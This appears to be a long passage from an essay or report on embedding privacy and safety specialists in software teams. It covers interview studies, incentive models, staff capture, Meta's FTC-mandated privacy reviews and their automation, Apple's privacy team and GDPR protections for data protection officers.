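If distance from engineers were the only problem, people who work beside them should have much more success. *Privacy Champions in Software Teams* (Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea, 2021) reports interviews with twelve people who promoted users' privacy from within software teams. The researchers asked for nominations to find people whose colleagues recognized them in this role. Eight had an official title or role related to privacy or security, and some of the others did the work unpaid, on top of an ordinary engineering job.

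Eleven of the twelve had met indifference or open annoyance. Nine described conflicts with deadlines, costs or the product's performance. Eight complained that privacy was difficult to measure, which made it hard to argue for more time or money. One engineer's company protected users by placing them in groups whose members looked alike in the data, but it had not worked out whether a group needed three people or a hundred.

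Ten of the champions found design and code reviews useful, and some stressed that reviews should happen before the team starts building. One explained that once a feature is finished, the team moves on and never goes back to build a more private version. Instead of checklists, the champions preferred open questions, such as what user data passes through a service and what somebody could learn about a user from it. Public support from senior managers also helped, as did having one or two privacy experts in each team. One champion, a former privacy architect, encouraged teams to cooperate by pointing out that they would need less paperwork to pass a privacy audit if they worked with the privacy experts on the design.

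Shaming a team for its mistakes did not work. One champion said it makes developers defensive and secretive, because they start to wonder how to stay out of trouble with the privacy team. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts similar behavior when a subordinate expects a boss to use information against him.

Even well-placed champions could lack standing. A software engineer told Tahaei and colleagues that privacy work was not part of the job, so it brought little recognition or pay. A research engineer found that colleagues overlooked her in meetings, probably because she was a woman, so she sent her opinions to her director, who raised them for her. The champions were judging their own methods, and the interviews can't show whether the products became more private.

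### Full-time privacy engineers

Privacy engineers have more expertise and a clearer mandate than volunteers. They turn legal rules into technical requirements, review product plans for problems and sometimes check that teams have fixed them. Samarin, Rao Narla and colleagues interviewed 27 people in the United States who considered themselves privacy engineers for *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession* (2025). About half worked for organizations with at least 100,000 employees.

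These specialists still struggled with their employers' incentives. Product teams wanted to release features quickly and collect more data, and one privacy engineer called the resulting arguments "almost like a political struggle". Some said that privacy got attention only after an incident or a regulator's inquiry. Most also described informal evaluations of their work. Managers might judge them by the absence of privacy incidents, which is hard to credit to any one person, or by what their peers thought of them. A specialist who talks a team out of a risky feature may have little to show for it at her next review, and may have annoyed peers whose opinions affect that review.

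Privacy engineers in legal departments could appeal to regulations but had difficulty getting technical changes made. Those in engineering departments could influence a system's design more easily but found it harder to get the lawyers' approval. This is some of the most direct evidence on how reporting lines affect what such teams can do, and it favors neither department. It is also a reason to consider dual reporting, though Samarin and colleagues did not test whether that would combine the advantages.

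Technical skill helped specialists read the code and suggest fixes that the team could build. Several privacy engineers also took their concerns directly to executives, which led to policy changes and more resources for privacy work. The specialists reported these successes themselves, but the results are more concrete than a general improvement in attitudes.

### Interface designers with little say

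Interface designers decide what users see on a screen and often which details a form collects. In *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law*, Yao, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed twelve designers in seven countries who already cared about privacy. They found five of them through articles the designers had written. Half of the twelve had less than five years of experience, and several were freelancers or consultants, so they probably had less power than senior designers at large companies typically do.

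Designers' most serious problem was that other people made the decisions. A designer could propose a more private version, but clients or managers could turn it down, and developers might say the system needed the data anyway. Designers also had no control over what happened to information after a user entered it. Some worked to such tight deadlines that privacy, one said, "might be the first thing that goes" when managers look for savings. Designers also found the law hard to apply. One who had read the EU's data protection rules could find no good examples to copy, although examples of accessible web design were easy to find.

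Some designers had found ways to exert influence. One wrote ethical principles, including privacy, into the design brief so that the people who built the product would have to consider them. A consultant asked clients whether they really needed users' birthdays. Another designer's former company sent recruitment emails without an unsubscribe option, and the team leader knew but did nothing. The designer began to push back after learning that people in some countries could sue. A legal requirement can be the most useful argument for someone with no authority.

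### Which failures embedding would fix

A privacy specialist who attends design meetings doesn't have to wait for an engineer to notice a problem. She can explain why encryption isn't enough, turn a vague rule into a technical requirement, and object while the design is still easy to change. Embedding should therefore fix many of the failures Waldman's engineers described, if the specialist understands privacy and attends the meetings. Google's experience suggests that a company can formally assign representatives to design teams and still end up with a security check just before launch.

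Embedding would help less with turnover. A specialist who stays while the engineers around her change can remember why the team made a decision, but she still has to win the trust of each new colleague. If she leaves too, the team loses that knowledge.

Embedding would do very little to reduce the pressure for profit. The champions and designers already worked close to the product, but they still lacked time, rewards and the power to refuse. Like the embedded team in the earlier example, they were likely to spot a problem but unlikely to prevail. The privacy engineers who won policy changes had gone to executives, and the engineers Waldman found most committed worked where executives or a regulator had made privacy a concern for the product team's own managers.

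Access to executives guarantees that they will hear an argument, but they may still reject it. Yao and colleagues interviewed a designer at an online retailer who saw a dispute over a cookie consent banner go all the way up to management, which decided to do only the minimum necessary.

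## How embedded specialists come to serve product goals

A specialist is captured when she stops giving unwelcome advice, not when managers overrule her. This can happen without anyone asking her to lower her standards, because a product manager appraises her work, the team measures its success by launches and growth, and she needs her colleagues' goodwill to do her job. Over time the job may shrink to paperwork, and the people who object most may leave. Each of these steps would leave signs visible to an outsider, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

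### Who appraises the specialist, and for what

Like the privacy engineers whom Samarin and colleagues interviewed, an embedded specialist may have little to show for the harms she prevents, but the product manager who reviews her work sees every delay she causes. So even a fair-minded manager will probably undervalue her work, and the specialist will soon notice what earns a good rating.

Interviews with AI ethics staff suggest that companies' usual measures of success make this worse. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations on four continents. Many described performance measures that left out responsible AI work, and companies that acted mainly under outside pressure. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product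 development. These workers struggled to get attention for ethics at companies focused on product launches, and found it hard to express ethics in the numbers their companies rewarded.

The more recent review by Deng and colleagues suggests that this problem is widespread. But Rakova's and Ali's teams relied on what staff told them, and neither compared specialists who answered to a product manager with those who answered to someone else. Their studies provide good evidence that companies reward launches, but only indirect evidence about who should write specialists' performance reviews.

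A company's records could fill that gap. If this kind of pressure existed, the review criteria would include launches, adoption or growth, but not the problems a specialist found. Specialists who had delayed a launch would also receive lower ratings afterwards than those who hadn't.

### Why rewards for launches draw effort away from safety

A specialist can respond to such rewards without being cynical. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show how paying for one task can damage another that the employer also values. In their example, test scores measure students' basic skills but not their curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher whose pay depends on scores has a reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

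In their model, a worker divides her attention between a task her employer can measure and one he can't. He pays her a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. An hour of work takes the same effort on either task. She also enjoys work up to a point, so she will do some for the fixed wage alone.

With any bonus for the measured task, however small, the worker now loses money for every hour she spends on the unmeasured one, so she stops doing it entirely. Without the bonus, she has no financial reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide her time as her employer asks. If the job is worthless unless somebody does the unmeasured task, the employer's best choice is to pay no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind unpredictable pay.

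Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks that compete less completely for the worker's attention. The best bonus for the measured task is then proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task makes effort on the other harder for the worker, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as she does more of it. The bonus should therefore shrink as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable or competes more strongly for her time. It can fall below zero, in which case the employer would do better discouraging the measured task.

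A safety specialist's measured task is helping the team launch on time, and her unmeasured task is looking for harms that nobody has noticed. The model suggests that she should receive no launch bonus. It also suggests that she shouldn't have a launch to deliver herself, because Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. Many companies combine the two. Most of the privacy contacts in Bamberger and Mulligan's research handled privacy on top of an ordinary job in a business unit, which was probably easier to measure.

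A fixed salary removes a reason to neglect safety, but the specialist still has to want to do the work. The model also assumes that the employer values both tasks. A product manager whose own bonus depends on launches may not mind if the specialist neglects safety.

### Ten launches, one of them flawed

Suppose a safety specialist works on a product team that launches ten features a year. She finds that one of the ten has a flaw serious enough to justify a delay, and she must decide whether to report it. The figures are invented.

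The product manager first sets the specialist's bonus. He pays her $2,000 for each on-time launch and deducts $5,000 if she delays one, because the delay makes him miss his own target. If she stays silent about a flaw, there is a one-in-five chance that someone traces it to her within the year, which would cost her $10,000, so silence costs her $2,000 on average.

| Who sets her bonus, and how | She stays silent | She reports the flaw |
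|---|---|---|
| Product manager, $2,000 per launch on time | $18,000 | $13,000 |
| Central office, fixed at $18,000 | $16,000 | $18,000 |
| Central office, $2,000 per delay | −$2,000 | $2,000 |

When the product manager pays her bonus, the specialist earns $5,000 more by staying silent about a flaw than by reporting it, so she also has little reason to look for flaws. If a central office pays her a fixed bonus instead, she gains $2,000 by reporting the flaw, and she still sits with the team, where she can find it.

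But a central office can also choose a bad measure. If it pays the specialist for each delay, she earns the most by delaying all ten launches, even though only one delay is justified. If she did that, the product team would soon stop telling her anything.

One year of launch records isn't enough to tell whether an embedded specialist is staying silent. If her team has ten launches a year and each has a one-in-ten chance of needing a delay, she has a 35% chance of a year without delays even if she catches every flaw. Over three years, that chance falls to about 4%. A long run of punctual launches is therefore a warning sign, unless design records show that the team was fixing problems earlier.

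### Keeping the team's goodwill

Even a specialist whose pay is safe depends on her colleagues to invite her to meetings and show her unfinished work. Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021), which draws on nearly four years of fieldwork at technology companies and, by Paul Ohm's count, 125 interviews, describes how this dependence can silence people. Ohm's review in the online law journal Jotwell highlights what Waldman calls the "access trap", in which privacy advocates come to believe that they should choose their battles because colleagues will cut them out of decisions if they complain about every violation. Another review, Cofone and Lalande's *Plus ça change*, points to Waldman's account of employees who arrive with a genuine interest in privacy and become "team players" who don't hold up innovation by mentioning privacy.

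It is often sensible for a specialist to choose which objections to raise, but she may start to judge a problem's importance by how the team will react to it. She would then object less often, less strongly and later, even though the team's plans were no safer. She might raise concerns privately but leave them out of the written review, and she would almost never escalate one.

However, some specialists who look captured are being tactful. For *Values by Design Imaginaries*, Wong (2020) interviewed user experience professionals at large technology companies who already saw protecting social values as part of their work. They often practiced what he calls "soft resistance", quietly steering a project toward those values while appearing to work as usual. An outsider who counted only objections would mistake them for people who had given up. The difference should show in the products, because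 successful soft resistance changes a design even when nobody records a dispute.

### When the job becomes paperwork

A specialist who wants to avoid disputes can always fill in forms instead of raising objections. The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how whole professions gradually come to work this way when she studied why inequality persisted in American workplaces for fifty years after the Civil Rights Act. Her account is the main source of the idea of symbolic compliance.

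Waldman (2020) argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* that a vague law leaves lawyers and personnel staff to decide what their company must do. In her account, they treat the law as a risk of lawsuits and respond with policies, training, complaint procedures and diversity officers. The company then handles disputes through these procedures, so its own employees decide what the law means in practice. Judges at first only mention the procedures, then treat them as evidence, and eventually may accept their existence as proof that the company obeyed the law. A company can then look compliant even if its diversity officer has no power and its review board rejects every complaint.

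Waldman argues that the same thing is happening to privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires privacy "by design" without clearly defining it, and the Federal Trade Commission demands "adequate" notice to consumers without defining adequacy. Both also call for records and assessments, which are easier for companies to produce than a more private product. The assessments are supposed to focus on risks to users, but a deputy general counsel told Waldman that many privacy risk programs he had seen dealt more with risks to the organization, "like the risk of a fine or lawsuits".

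Paperwork can also change what specialists think their job is. Waldman (2022), in *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, argues that people who repeatedly complete assessments come to think privacy law requires filling out documents. In the preface to *Industry Unbound*, Waldman recalls asking an acquaintance at Facebook how the company did right by its users' privacy. The acquaintance, who seemed sincere, pointed to the settings that put users "in control". Waldman then brought up Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained 87 million people's data without their knowledge, and asked about Facebook's argument that they had consented to its use. After a silence, the acquaintance said the company didn't always live up to its standards.

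AI ethics staff may face a similar pull. *Ethics Owners* (2020), by Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf, examines the people who coordinate ethics work at Silicon Valley companies. It describes staff who have to turn public criticism into procedures that fit the way their companies already work. Such procedures can help, but the easiest ones for a company to adopt are those that change the least.

If a specialist's job had turned into paperwork, she would deliver her assessments after the team had settled the design, and she would word them almost the same way for every product. The best check is to compare the design she approved with the design at the start of the assessment. If the designs almost never differ, her assessments probably have little effect.

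Waldman doesn't measure how many privacy programs have reached this point, and he says some companies take their procedures seriously. His interviews include those he conducted for *Designing Without Privacy*, so the accounts of former Google employees who remembered privacy staff ticking boxes appear in both articles and aren't independent evidence.

### When the people who object leave

A team can come to serve product goals even if none of its members changes their mind. For example, a team of ten specialists might include four who often object to launches. If three of those four leave and the company replaces them with people who rarely object, the share of frequent objectors falls from 40% to 10%.

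Ali and colleagues found reasons to expect such departures. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on, and those who raised concerns took considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalized groups. A ZDNET reviewer of *Industry Unbound* has watched friends who campaigned for privacy take jobs at companies that collect a lot of data, then either defend practices they had once criticized or, more often, quit. That is one writer's impression, but a company could test it by checking whether resignations cluster after disputes and whether replacements come from product jobs.

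Facebook's civic integrity team, the best-known case of this kind, worked on election misinformation and related threats. *TIME* reported in 2021 that its members had taken an informal oath to put the public's interest before Facebook's. In December 2020, a month after the U.S. presidential election, the company disbanded the team as a separate unit.

Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team, said on *60 Minutes* in 2021 that the company had concluded it no longer needed the team because the election had passed without riots. This was when she stopped trusting Facebook to invest enough in preventing harm. She left that year and gave internal documents to regulators and the press. In testimony to Congress, which Cofone and Lalande quote, she said that Facebook's leaders knew how to make its products safer but wouldn't make the necessary changes.

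Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, denied that the company had disbanded the team. He told *TIME* that the work continued and that Facebook had made the team part of a larger central integrity team, which could apply the methods developed for elections to other subjects, such as health.

Haugen and Rosen agree that the separate unit ended and its people moved, but disagree about whether those people kept their influence. Rosen could be right that the work continued, and Haugen could still be right that it mattered less, because the staff no longer had a unit of their own to argue for it. The attack on the U.S. Capitol weeks later doesn't show that the old team would have limited Facebook's part in the events. Neither Haugen's nor Rosen's public account includes a record of how often these staff changed a product decision before and after December 2020, which would be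 stronger evidence.

By Rosen's account, the specialists joined a bigger central group instead of reporting to individual product managers, so the case also doesn't test the simplest form of embedding. If Haugen is right, a safety team can lose its influence inside a central group too.

### Capture and neglect in central offices

Most of what *Industry Unbound* reports about privacy staff concerns companies sidelining them, rather than specialists gradually taking the side of the engineers they sat beside. According to Cofone and Lalande, companies often kept privacy staff out of product development, sometimes because they seemed to lack technical skill and sometimes because colleagues thought they would obstruct innovation. Waldman describes managers who moved budgets away from privacy, isolated privacy departments and put privacy advocates under bosses who stifled them.

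The privacy staff in the book therefore often served their companies' goals without working closely with product teams. Many held broader views of privacy than their employers, but those views rarely affected a product. The book is good evidence that a company can redirect its privacy staff, but it doesn't show that sitting near engineers causes this. Waldman even recommends integrating privacy professionals more closely into design teams, alongside stronger regulation and independent institutions outside the company.

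Other central staff face similar pressures. Waldman cites research by Robert Nelson and Laura Beth Nielsen, who found that companies' own lawyers routinely used their expertise to advance their employers' financial interests. The lawyers also had to make their advice "more palatable to businesspeople" to keep their place in decisions. A central office can protect a specialist from her product manager, but the head of that office still depends on a chief executive who may want the launch as much as the product manager does.

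Even outside assessors may defer to the company. Waldman points out that assessments under Federal Trade Commission consent orders can rest on the company's own assertions, whereas a true auditor would examine the evidence herself.

A central office can also stay independent and still have no effect. The German privacy officer's fifteen guidelines, for example, changed nothing. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook hired four prominent privacy advocates who had fiercely criticized the company. Ohm writes in Jotwell that early evidence suggests they had little success in changing its direction, but he relies largely on Haugen's disclosures, which he acknowledges were not mainly about privacy.

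Waldman says that some technology companies use only a few of the tactics he describes and some use none. In TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview*, Solove accepts many of Waldman's criticisms but thinks that many privacy programs are generally good. These differences between companies matter for where to put safety staff. If specialists can be captured or ignored both inside and outside a product team, a company that worries about capture has little reason to move them off the team, where they at least see the plans. It has more reason to change who sets their pay, and to make sure that person can support a delay without hurting their own position.

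## Product reviews and the power to stop a launch

An embedded specialist who finds a flaw needs backing when the product manager wants to launch anyway. A launch review can provide it, because the team then has to fix the flaw or persuade someone senior that it doesn't matter.

Meta's review is unusually well documented because a regulator wrote many of the rules. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had broken a 2012 order, partly by misleading users about how much control they had over their data. Protti (2020), Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, wrote in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* that the company had agreed to fundamentally change its approach to privacy.

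### The steps of a review

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy review before Facebook introduces any new or modified product, service or practice that uses personal information. A feature that let teenagers share their location with friends would need a review, and even a small change to an existing map could need one. The reviewers have to assess the risks, the safeguards, and whether users receive enough notice and, where necessary, give their consent.

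Projects that present a "material risk" also need a longer written report, the Privacy Review Statement. These projects include products for minors and products that use health, financial or biometric information. For the location feature, the company would have to describe what data it collects, how it uses, keeps and shares the data, how teenagers agree to this, and what could go wrong. It would also have to list any known safeguards it chose not to use, such as showing only a teenager's neighborhood, and explain why.

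According to Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, an undated company account, privacy experts from several departments then decide what has to change before launch. They can approve a project, reject it, or approve it on condition that the team adds safeguards. Here they might require location sharing to switch off after an hour. Meta later checks the code to confirm that the team built what it agreed to.

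If the team and the reviewers disagree, they must take the dispute to product and policy leaders and ultimately to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The FTC's order requires the company to record the review's "decision or recommendation", but it doesn't expressly require that a rejection prevent a launch. The law firm Kelley Drye read the order as slowing down risky products and opening them to deliberation without forbidding them. The reviewers can therefore delay a launch, but Zuckerberg has the final power to stop it.

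The reviews also leave a record outside the product team. Every quarter, compliance officers must send Zuckerberg and an outside assessor a summary of the riskier projects, the full statement for each one and a list of all privacy decisions. The FTC can ask for a copy. Executives who reject a safeguard should therefore expect the assessor to see their reasons, which may restrain them more than the reviewers' objections do.

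### Who answers for the review

The order required Facebook to appoint compliance officers outside the product teams, including the chief privacy officer for product. A privacy committee of the board approves these appointments, and the company can remove a compliance officer only if a majority of the committee agrees. This protects the heads of the privacy program from being removed by an executive who resents delays. The order doesn't give specialists in product teams similar protection or specify who sets their pay.

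Only independent directors can sit on the committee, which must meet at least four times a year. Managers brief it every quarter on the privacy program and any serious risks, but the committee must also meet the assessor without managers present. Shareholders need two-thirds of the votes, instead of the usual majority, to remove a director for doing this work in good faith.

Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must sign a certificate each quarter stating that the privacy program complies with the order in all material respects, and that the company has corrected or disclosed to the FTC any serious violation they know of. A second certificate, covering the whole order, is due every year. Zuckerberg can base his signature on his own knowledge, statements from staff, and summaries of the reviews and data incidents. He doesn't have to read the full reports, so a problem that staff leave out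 of a summary may never reach him. Still, a chief executive who signs such certificates has a personal reason to want a review that works.

The company picks the outside assessor, subject to approval by the board committee and the FTC. The assessor examined the program's first 180 days and must report every two years for twenty years after that. The order bars findings that rely mainly on what managers say, which addresses Waldman's complaint about such assessments.

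### The assessor's findings and the FTC's proposed pause

The first assessor was the consulting firm Protiviti, whose 230-page report covered October 2020 to April 2021. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* quotes the report's finding that "substantial additional work is required". Protti told the FTC that the report also confirmed the order had been a "watershed moment" for the company. Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) said the agreement had improved virtually every aspect of how the company protected privacy. These findings are compatible, since a six-month-old program could easily be much better than its predecessor and still have serious gaps.

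In 2023 the FTC used the assessment to argue that the company had failed to set up an effective privacy program. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* says the number and severity of the gaps put the public at substantial risk. The agency's supporting findings have more than 1,100 numbered paragraphs, about a thousand of them on the assessor's work. But the public version redacts the details about Privacy Review, so outsiders can't tell whether teams submitted projects late, reviewers missed risks, or something else went wrong.

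The FTC's other allegations are easier to examine. Facebook had promised to stop giving apps new data about people who hadn't used them for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving it until mid-2020. The company had also told parents that children using Messenger Kids could talk only to contacts the parents had approved, but coding errors let some children join group chats and video calls with unapproved contacts. Reviewers could have approved both designs without noticing anything wrong, because the problem was software that didn't work as promised. The Messenger Kids errors ended in July 2019, before the new reviews began, so they aren't evidence against those reviews, but they do show why someone has to check the code as well as the design.

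The FTC proposed a much stronger power to stop launches. Under the proposal, Meta could not release any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program fully complied with the order and had no material gaps.

Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* objects that the pause would turn the assessor into the "master of all new launches". The concern is reasonable, since a gap in employee training, for example, could hold up an unrelated feature that would make users safer. But executives would also have a powerful reason to give the privacy program enough staff, because every product team's schedule would depend on it.

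The proposal has been stuck in a dispute about who can change the settlement. At a November 2024 hearing, Meta's lawyer said the company "vigorously" disputed the allegations and argued that the agency couldn't rewrite the order in this way (FTC, 2024). In its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, the FTC ruled that it could. Meta had also gone to a federal district court, which decided that it had no jurisdiction over the agency's proceedings. In May 2025, an appeals court reversed that decision and sent the case back (Randolph, 2025).

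In April 2026, the U.S. government asked the district court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the FTC, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). In November, a lawyer for Meta told the judge that only his court, not the agency, had authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The courts have spent these years on jurisdiction rather than how well the reviews work, and the proposed pause has not taken effect.

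### How a review loses its force

Even a legally required review can come too late. The FTC's order requires Meta to review a product before introducing it, but the review can come after engineers have designed it. A team can comply by submitting a finished feature a week before launch, when rewording a notice is much easier than stopping the data collection. Meta tries to start earlier by placing privacy teams inside its product groups and having product teams spend an average of six to eight weeks, twice a year, planning privacy work.

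The number of reviews is also a problem. Meta says it reviews an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month, or more than 60 every working day. It also says that over 3,000 people focus mainly on privacy, but they have many duties besides these reviews. Nobody can examine every small change as closely as a new product for children, so the company has to sort them, usually based on what the product team says about its own project.

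A team can avoid a long delay by describing its project as low risk, even without lying. An engineer who thinks privacy means encryption, as several of Waldman's interviewees did, could answer every question honestly and still not mention that the feature collects far more data than it needs.

Deadlines also affect what reviewers ask for. If the marketing campaign has already started, reviewers may approve the launch on condition that the team makes a fix later. But the team may never return to a finished feature, as one of the champions in Tahaei and colleagues' study warned. A condition is much stronger if the software can't go out until someone has checked the fix.

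Executives can weaken reviews by overruling only a few of them, because reviewers who take two or three disputes to the chief executive and lose will probably stop escalating similar ones.

### Meta automates most of its reviews

According to the research firm EMARKETER, The Information reported in February 2025 that Meta's privacy teams might lose authority over decisions to delay launches. Three months later, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) described internal documents showing that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The reporters also spoke to current and former employees.

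Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. Now a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies risks and sets requirements. The team must verify that it has met those requirements before launch. People still review some projects, for example when the risks are new or the team wants more advice, but the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

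Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating decisions on sensitive subjects, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and data in the European Union.

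Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that their employers don't judge them mainly on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta says privacy is a "core component" of engineers' performance evaluations. Both could be right, since an engineer's evaluation can include privacy but depend more on how quickly her team launches.

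Automation also has advantages. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought it could cut duplicated effort, though she wanted people to keep checking it. If software clears the trivial changes, reviewers have more time for the dangerous ones. Whether this makes products safer depends mostly on how well the software and the questionnaire distinguish between the two.

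As an invented example, suppose a company has 1,000 launches a year and 50 of them have a serious flaw. Reviewers who have to read all 1,000 are rushed and catch 60% of the flaws, or 30. If an automated system picks 100 launches for them to read instead, they catch 90% of the flaws in those. They catch 36 flaws if 40 of the flawed launches are among the 100. But if product teams understate their risks and only 30 flawed launches reach the reviewers, the reviewers catch 27. The automated system leads to more flaws being caught only if it sends reviewers at least 34 of the 50 flawed launches.

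Audits could reveal bad sorting only if they are large enough. In the better case, ten flawed projects remain among the 900 that the software approved. An auditor who examines 100 of those 900 at random has about a 70% chance of picking at least one of the ten, and still has to recognize the flaw. Meta's promise to audit automated decisions means little unless we know how many decisions the company checks and how it chooses them.

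The FTC's order probably doesn't prohibit automated reviews. It requires a review that assesses the risks but doesn't require a person to conduct it, and it directs the company to adjust its program when more efficient methods appear. A regulator could still argue that an instant decision based on a product team's questionnaire is too superficial to count as an assessment.

### Staff cuts and the new Risk Review

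A few months later, in October 2025, Meta told its privacy and risk teams that it would eliminate more than 100 jobs, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider. Protti wrote in a memo that Meta had moved from individual manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process, so "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did." The company also appeared to be merging several compliance teams into one office run from London.

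Radical Compliance, a blog for compliance professionals, doubts that AI explains the cuts. The published parts of the memo mention automated processes but not AI, and Meta had gone through several rounds of heavy hiring and layoffs since 2020. Meta might simply have improved a disorganized process as it grew. The cuts were also small compared with the 3,000 people Meta says work mainly on privacy. They would matter more if they removed the people who knew enough to challenge an automated approval, but the reports don't show this.

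By March 2026 Meta had turned Privacy Review into a company-wide Risk Review that also covers safety and security. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, says the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI fills in forms, finds the relevant legal requirements, and scans proposals and code while engineers are still working on them. AI usually does the first pass, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or especially important cases. Protti wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

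A tool that finds problems while engineers are writing code could prevent a lot of late reviews and reach the many engineers who never meet a privacy specialist. Protti says that the system identifies risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently, but he doesn't give error rates or say how many launches it changed. It is also unclear whether experts check every AI decision or only a sample. In the 2025 documents, most projects got an answer without a person looking at them first.

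The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, raises a more basic objection in *Does Meta Care About User Safety*. It argues that a reviewer has to understand who will use a product, in what setting, and whom it might harm, and that AI can't assess this accurately. That claim is too broad for 2026, when AI models can do a good deal of expert work. A more lasting problem is that even a very capable model can miss a risk if the product team leaves out the facts that would reveal it.

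In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). The case concerned old conduct, including what Facebook had told consumers about its data practices, so it isn't evidence of how well today's reviews work. But the penalty came more than eight years after the scandal became public, and a product manager whose bonus depends on this year's launches has little reason to worry about a fine that may arrive after she has left.

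### Apple's small group of specialists

Reuters reported in 2016 that Apple relied on a much smaller group for its privacy work. A few specialists joined projects early, while engineers could still change the design, and took disputes to top executives. They could therefore spot problems and had a good chance of winning disputes over them.

Apple's business made this easier because the company earned most of its money from selling devices. A limit on data collection usually cost it less than it would have cost Facebook, which depended on targeted advertising. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the specialists and the executives wanted similar things. A few people couldn't have handled 1,400 reviews a month, so Apple's arrangement may suit only a company that launches fewer products or lets its specialists choose which ones to examine.

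In 2019 the *Guardian* reported that contractors who checked the quality of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, regularly heard private conversations in users' recordings. Apple suspended the program, apologized, and later made sharing recordings optional. The specialists may not have known enough about how contractors handled the recordings, may have objected and lost, or may have thought the risk acceptable. In any case, their early involvement and access to top executives did not prevent a practice that Apple abandoned once the public learned of it.

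### What a review adds to an embedded specialist

Reviewers mostly see what a product team chooses to submit. An embedded specialist can also see what the team left out, correct a misleading questionnaire, and suggest a different design months before the review. The review gives her advice more weight, because she can warn the team that a design is unlikely to pass. She can also keep her colleagues' trust more easily because someone else makes the final decision.

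A review helps only if the embedded safety specialist can make it happen. In the system Allyn and Bond describe, the product team decides, for most projects, whether a person reviews them. A specialist who answers to that team's manager may be unable to insist on a human review. A company could easily fix this by letting her request one without the manager's permission and sending a record of each request to the central office.

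A review becomes symbolic compliance when its result no longer depends on what the reviewers find. This is likely if the company has already announced the launch date, if nobody checks the product team's own description of the risk, or if executives can reject a safeguard without giving reasons. As with other privacy paperwork, the best check is whether designs change between submission and release. Meta's quarterly reports to its assessor could be a starting point. Comparing launches before and after the 2025 automation would show whether reviews still change products, but Protti's account of the new system doesn't include such a comparison.

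## Independence protected by law or by the board

A specialist who insists on a review against her manager's wishes may get a poor appraisal or lose her job. European law tries to protect one person in each organization it covers, the data protection officer (DPO), from that risk. Articles 37 to 39 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, set out who must appoint a DPO, how the organization must treat her, and what she does.

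Public authorities must appoint a data protection officer (DPO), and so must companies whose core business involves monitoring people regularly and on a large scale, or handling large amounts of sensitive data such as health information. The requirement would cover an advertising network that follows people across websites, but not a bakery with a customer list. The DPO can be an employee or an outside contractor.

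Under Article 38 of the GDPR, an organization must involve its data protection officer properly and in good time in every issue that concerns personal data, and give her the resources she needs and access to the data and systems. Nobody may instruct her on how to carry out her tasks, and the organization may not dismiss or penalize her for performing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management. She can have other duties as long as they don't create a conflict of interests.

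Under Article 39 of the GDPR, a data protection officer advises the organization and its staff, monitors whether they obey the law, advises on impact assessments when asked, and deals with the regulator. None of these tasks gives her the right to approve or block a product, so the GDPR does not meet the test of being able to stop a launch. Of the other three tests of influence, it covers early access and escalation, and partly covers survival.

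### When a company can dismiss its DPO

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) examined data protection officers' (DPOs') protection from dismissal in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). Leistritz, a German company, hired a head of legal affairs in January 2018 and made her its DPO two weeks later. In July it gave her notice because it was reorganizing and planned to outsource its legal and data protection work. If a company was required to have a DPO, German law let it end that person's employment only for "just cause", meaning a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. The lower German courts ruled that a reorganization was not serious enough.

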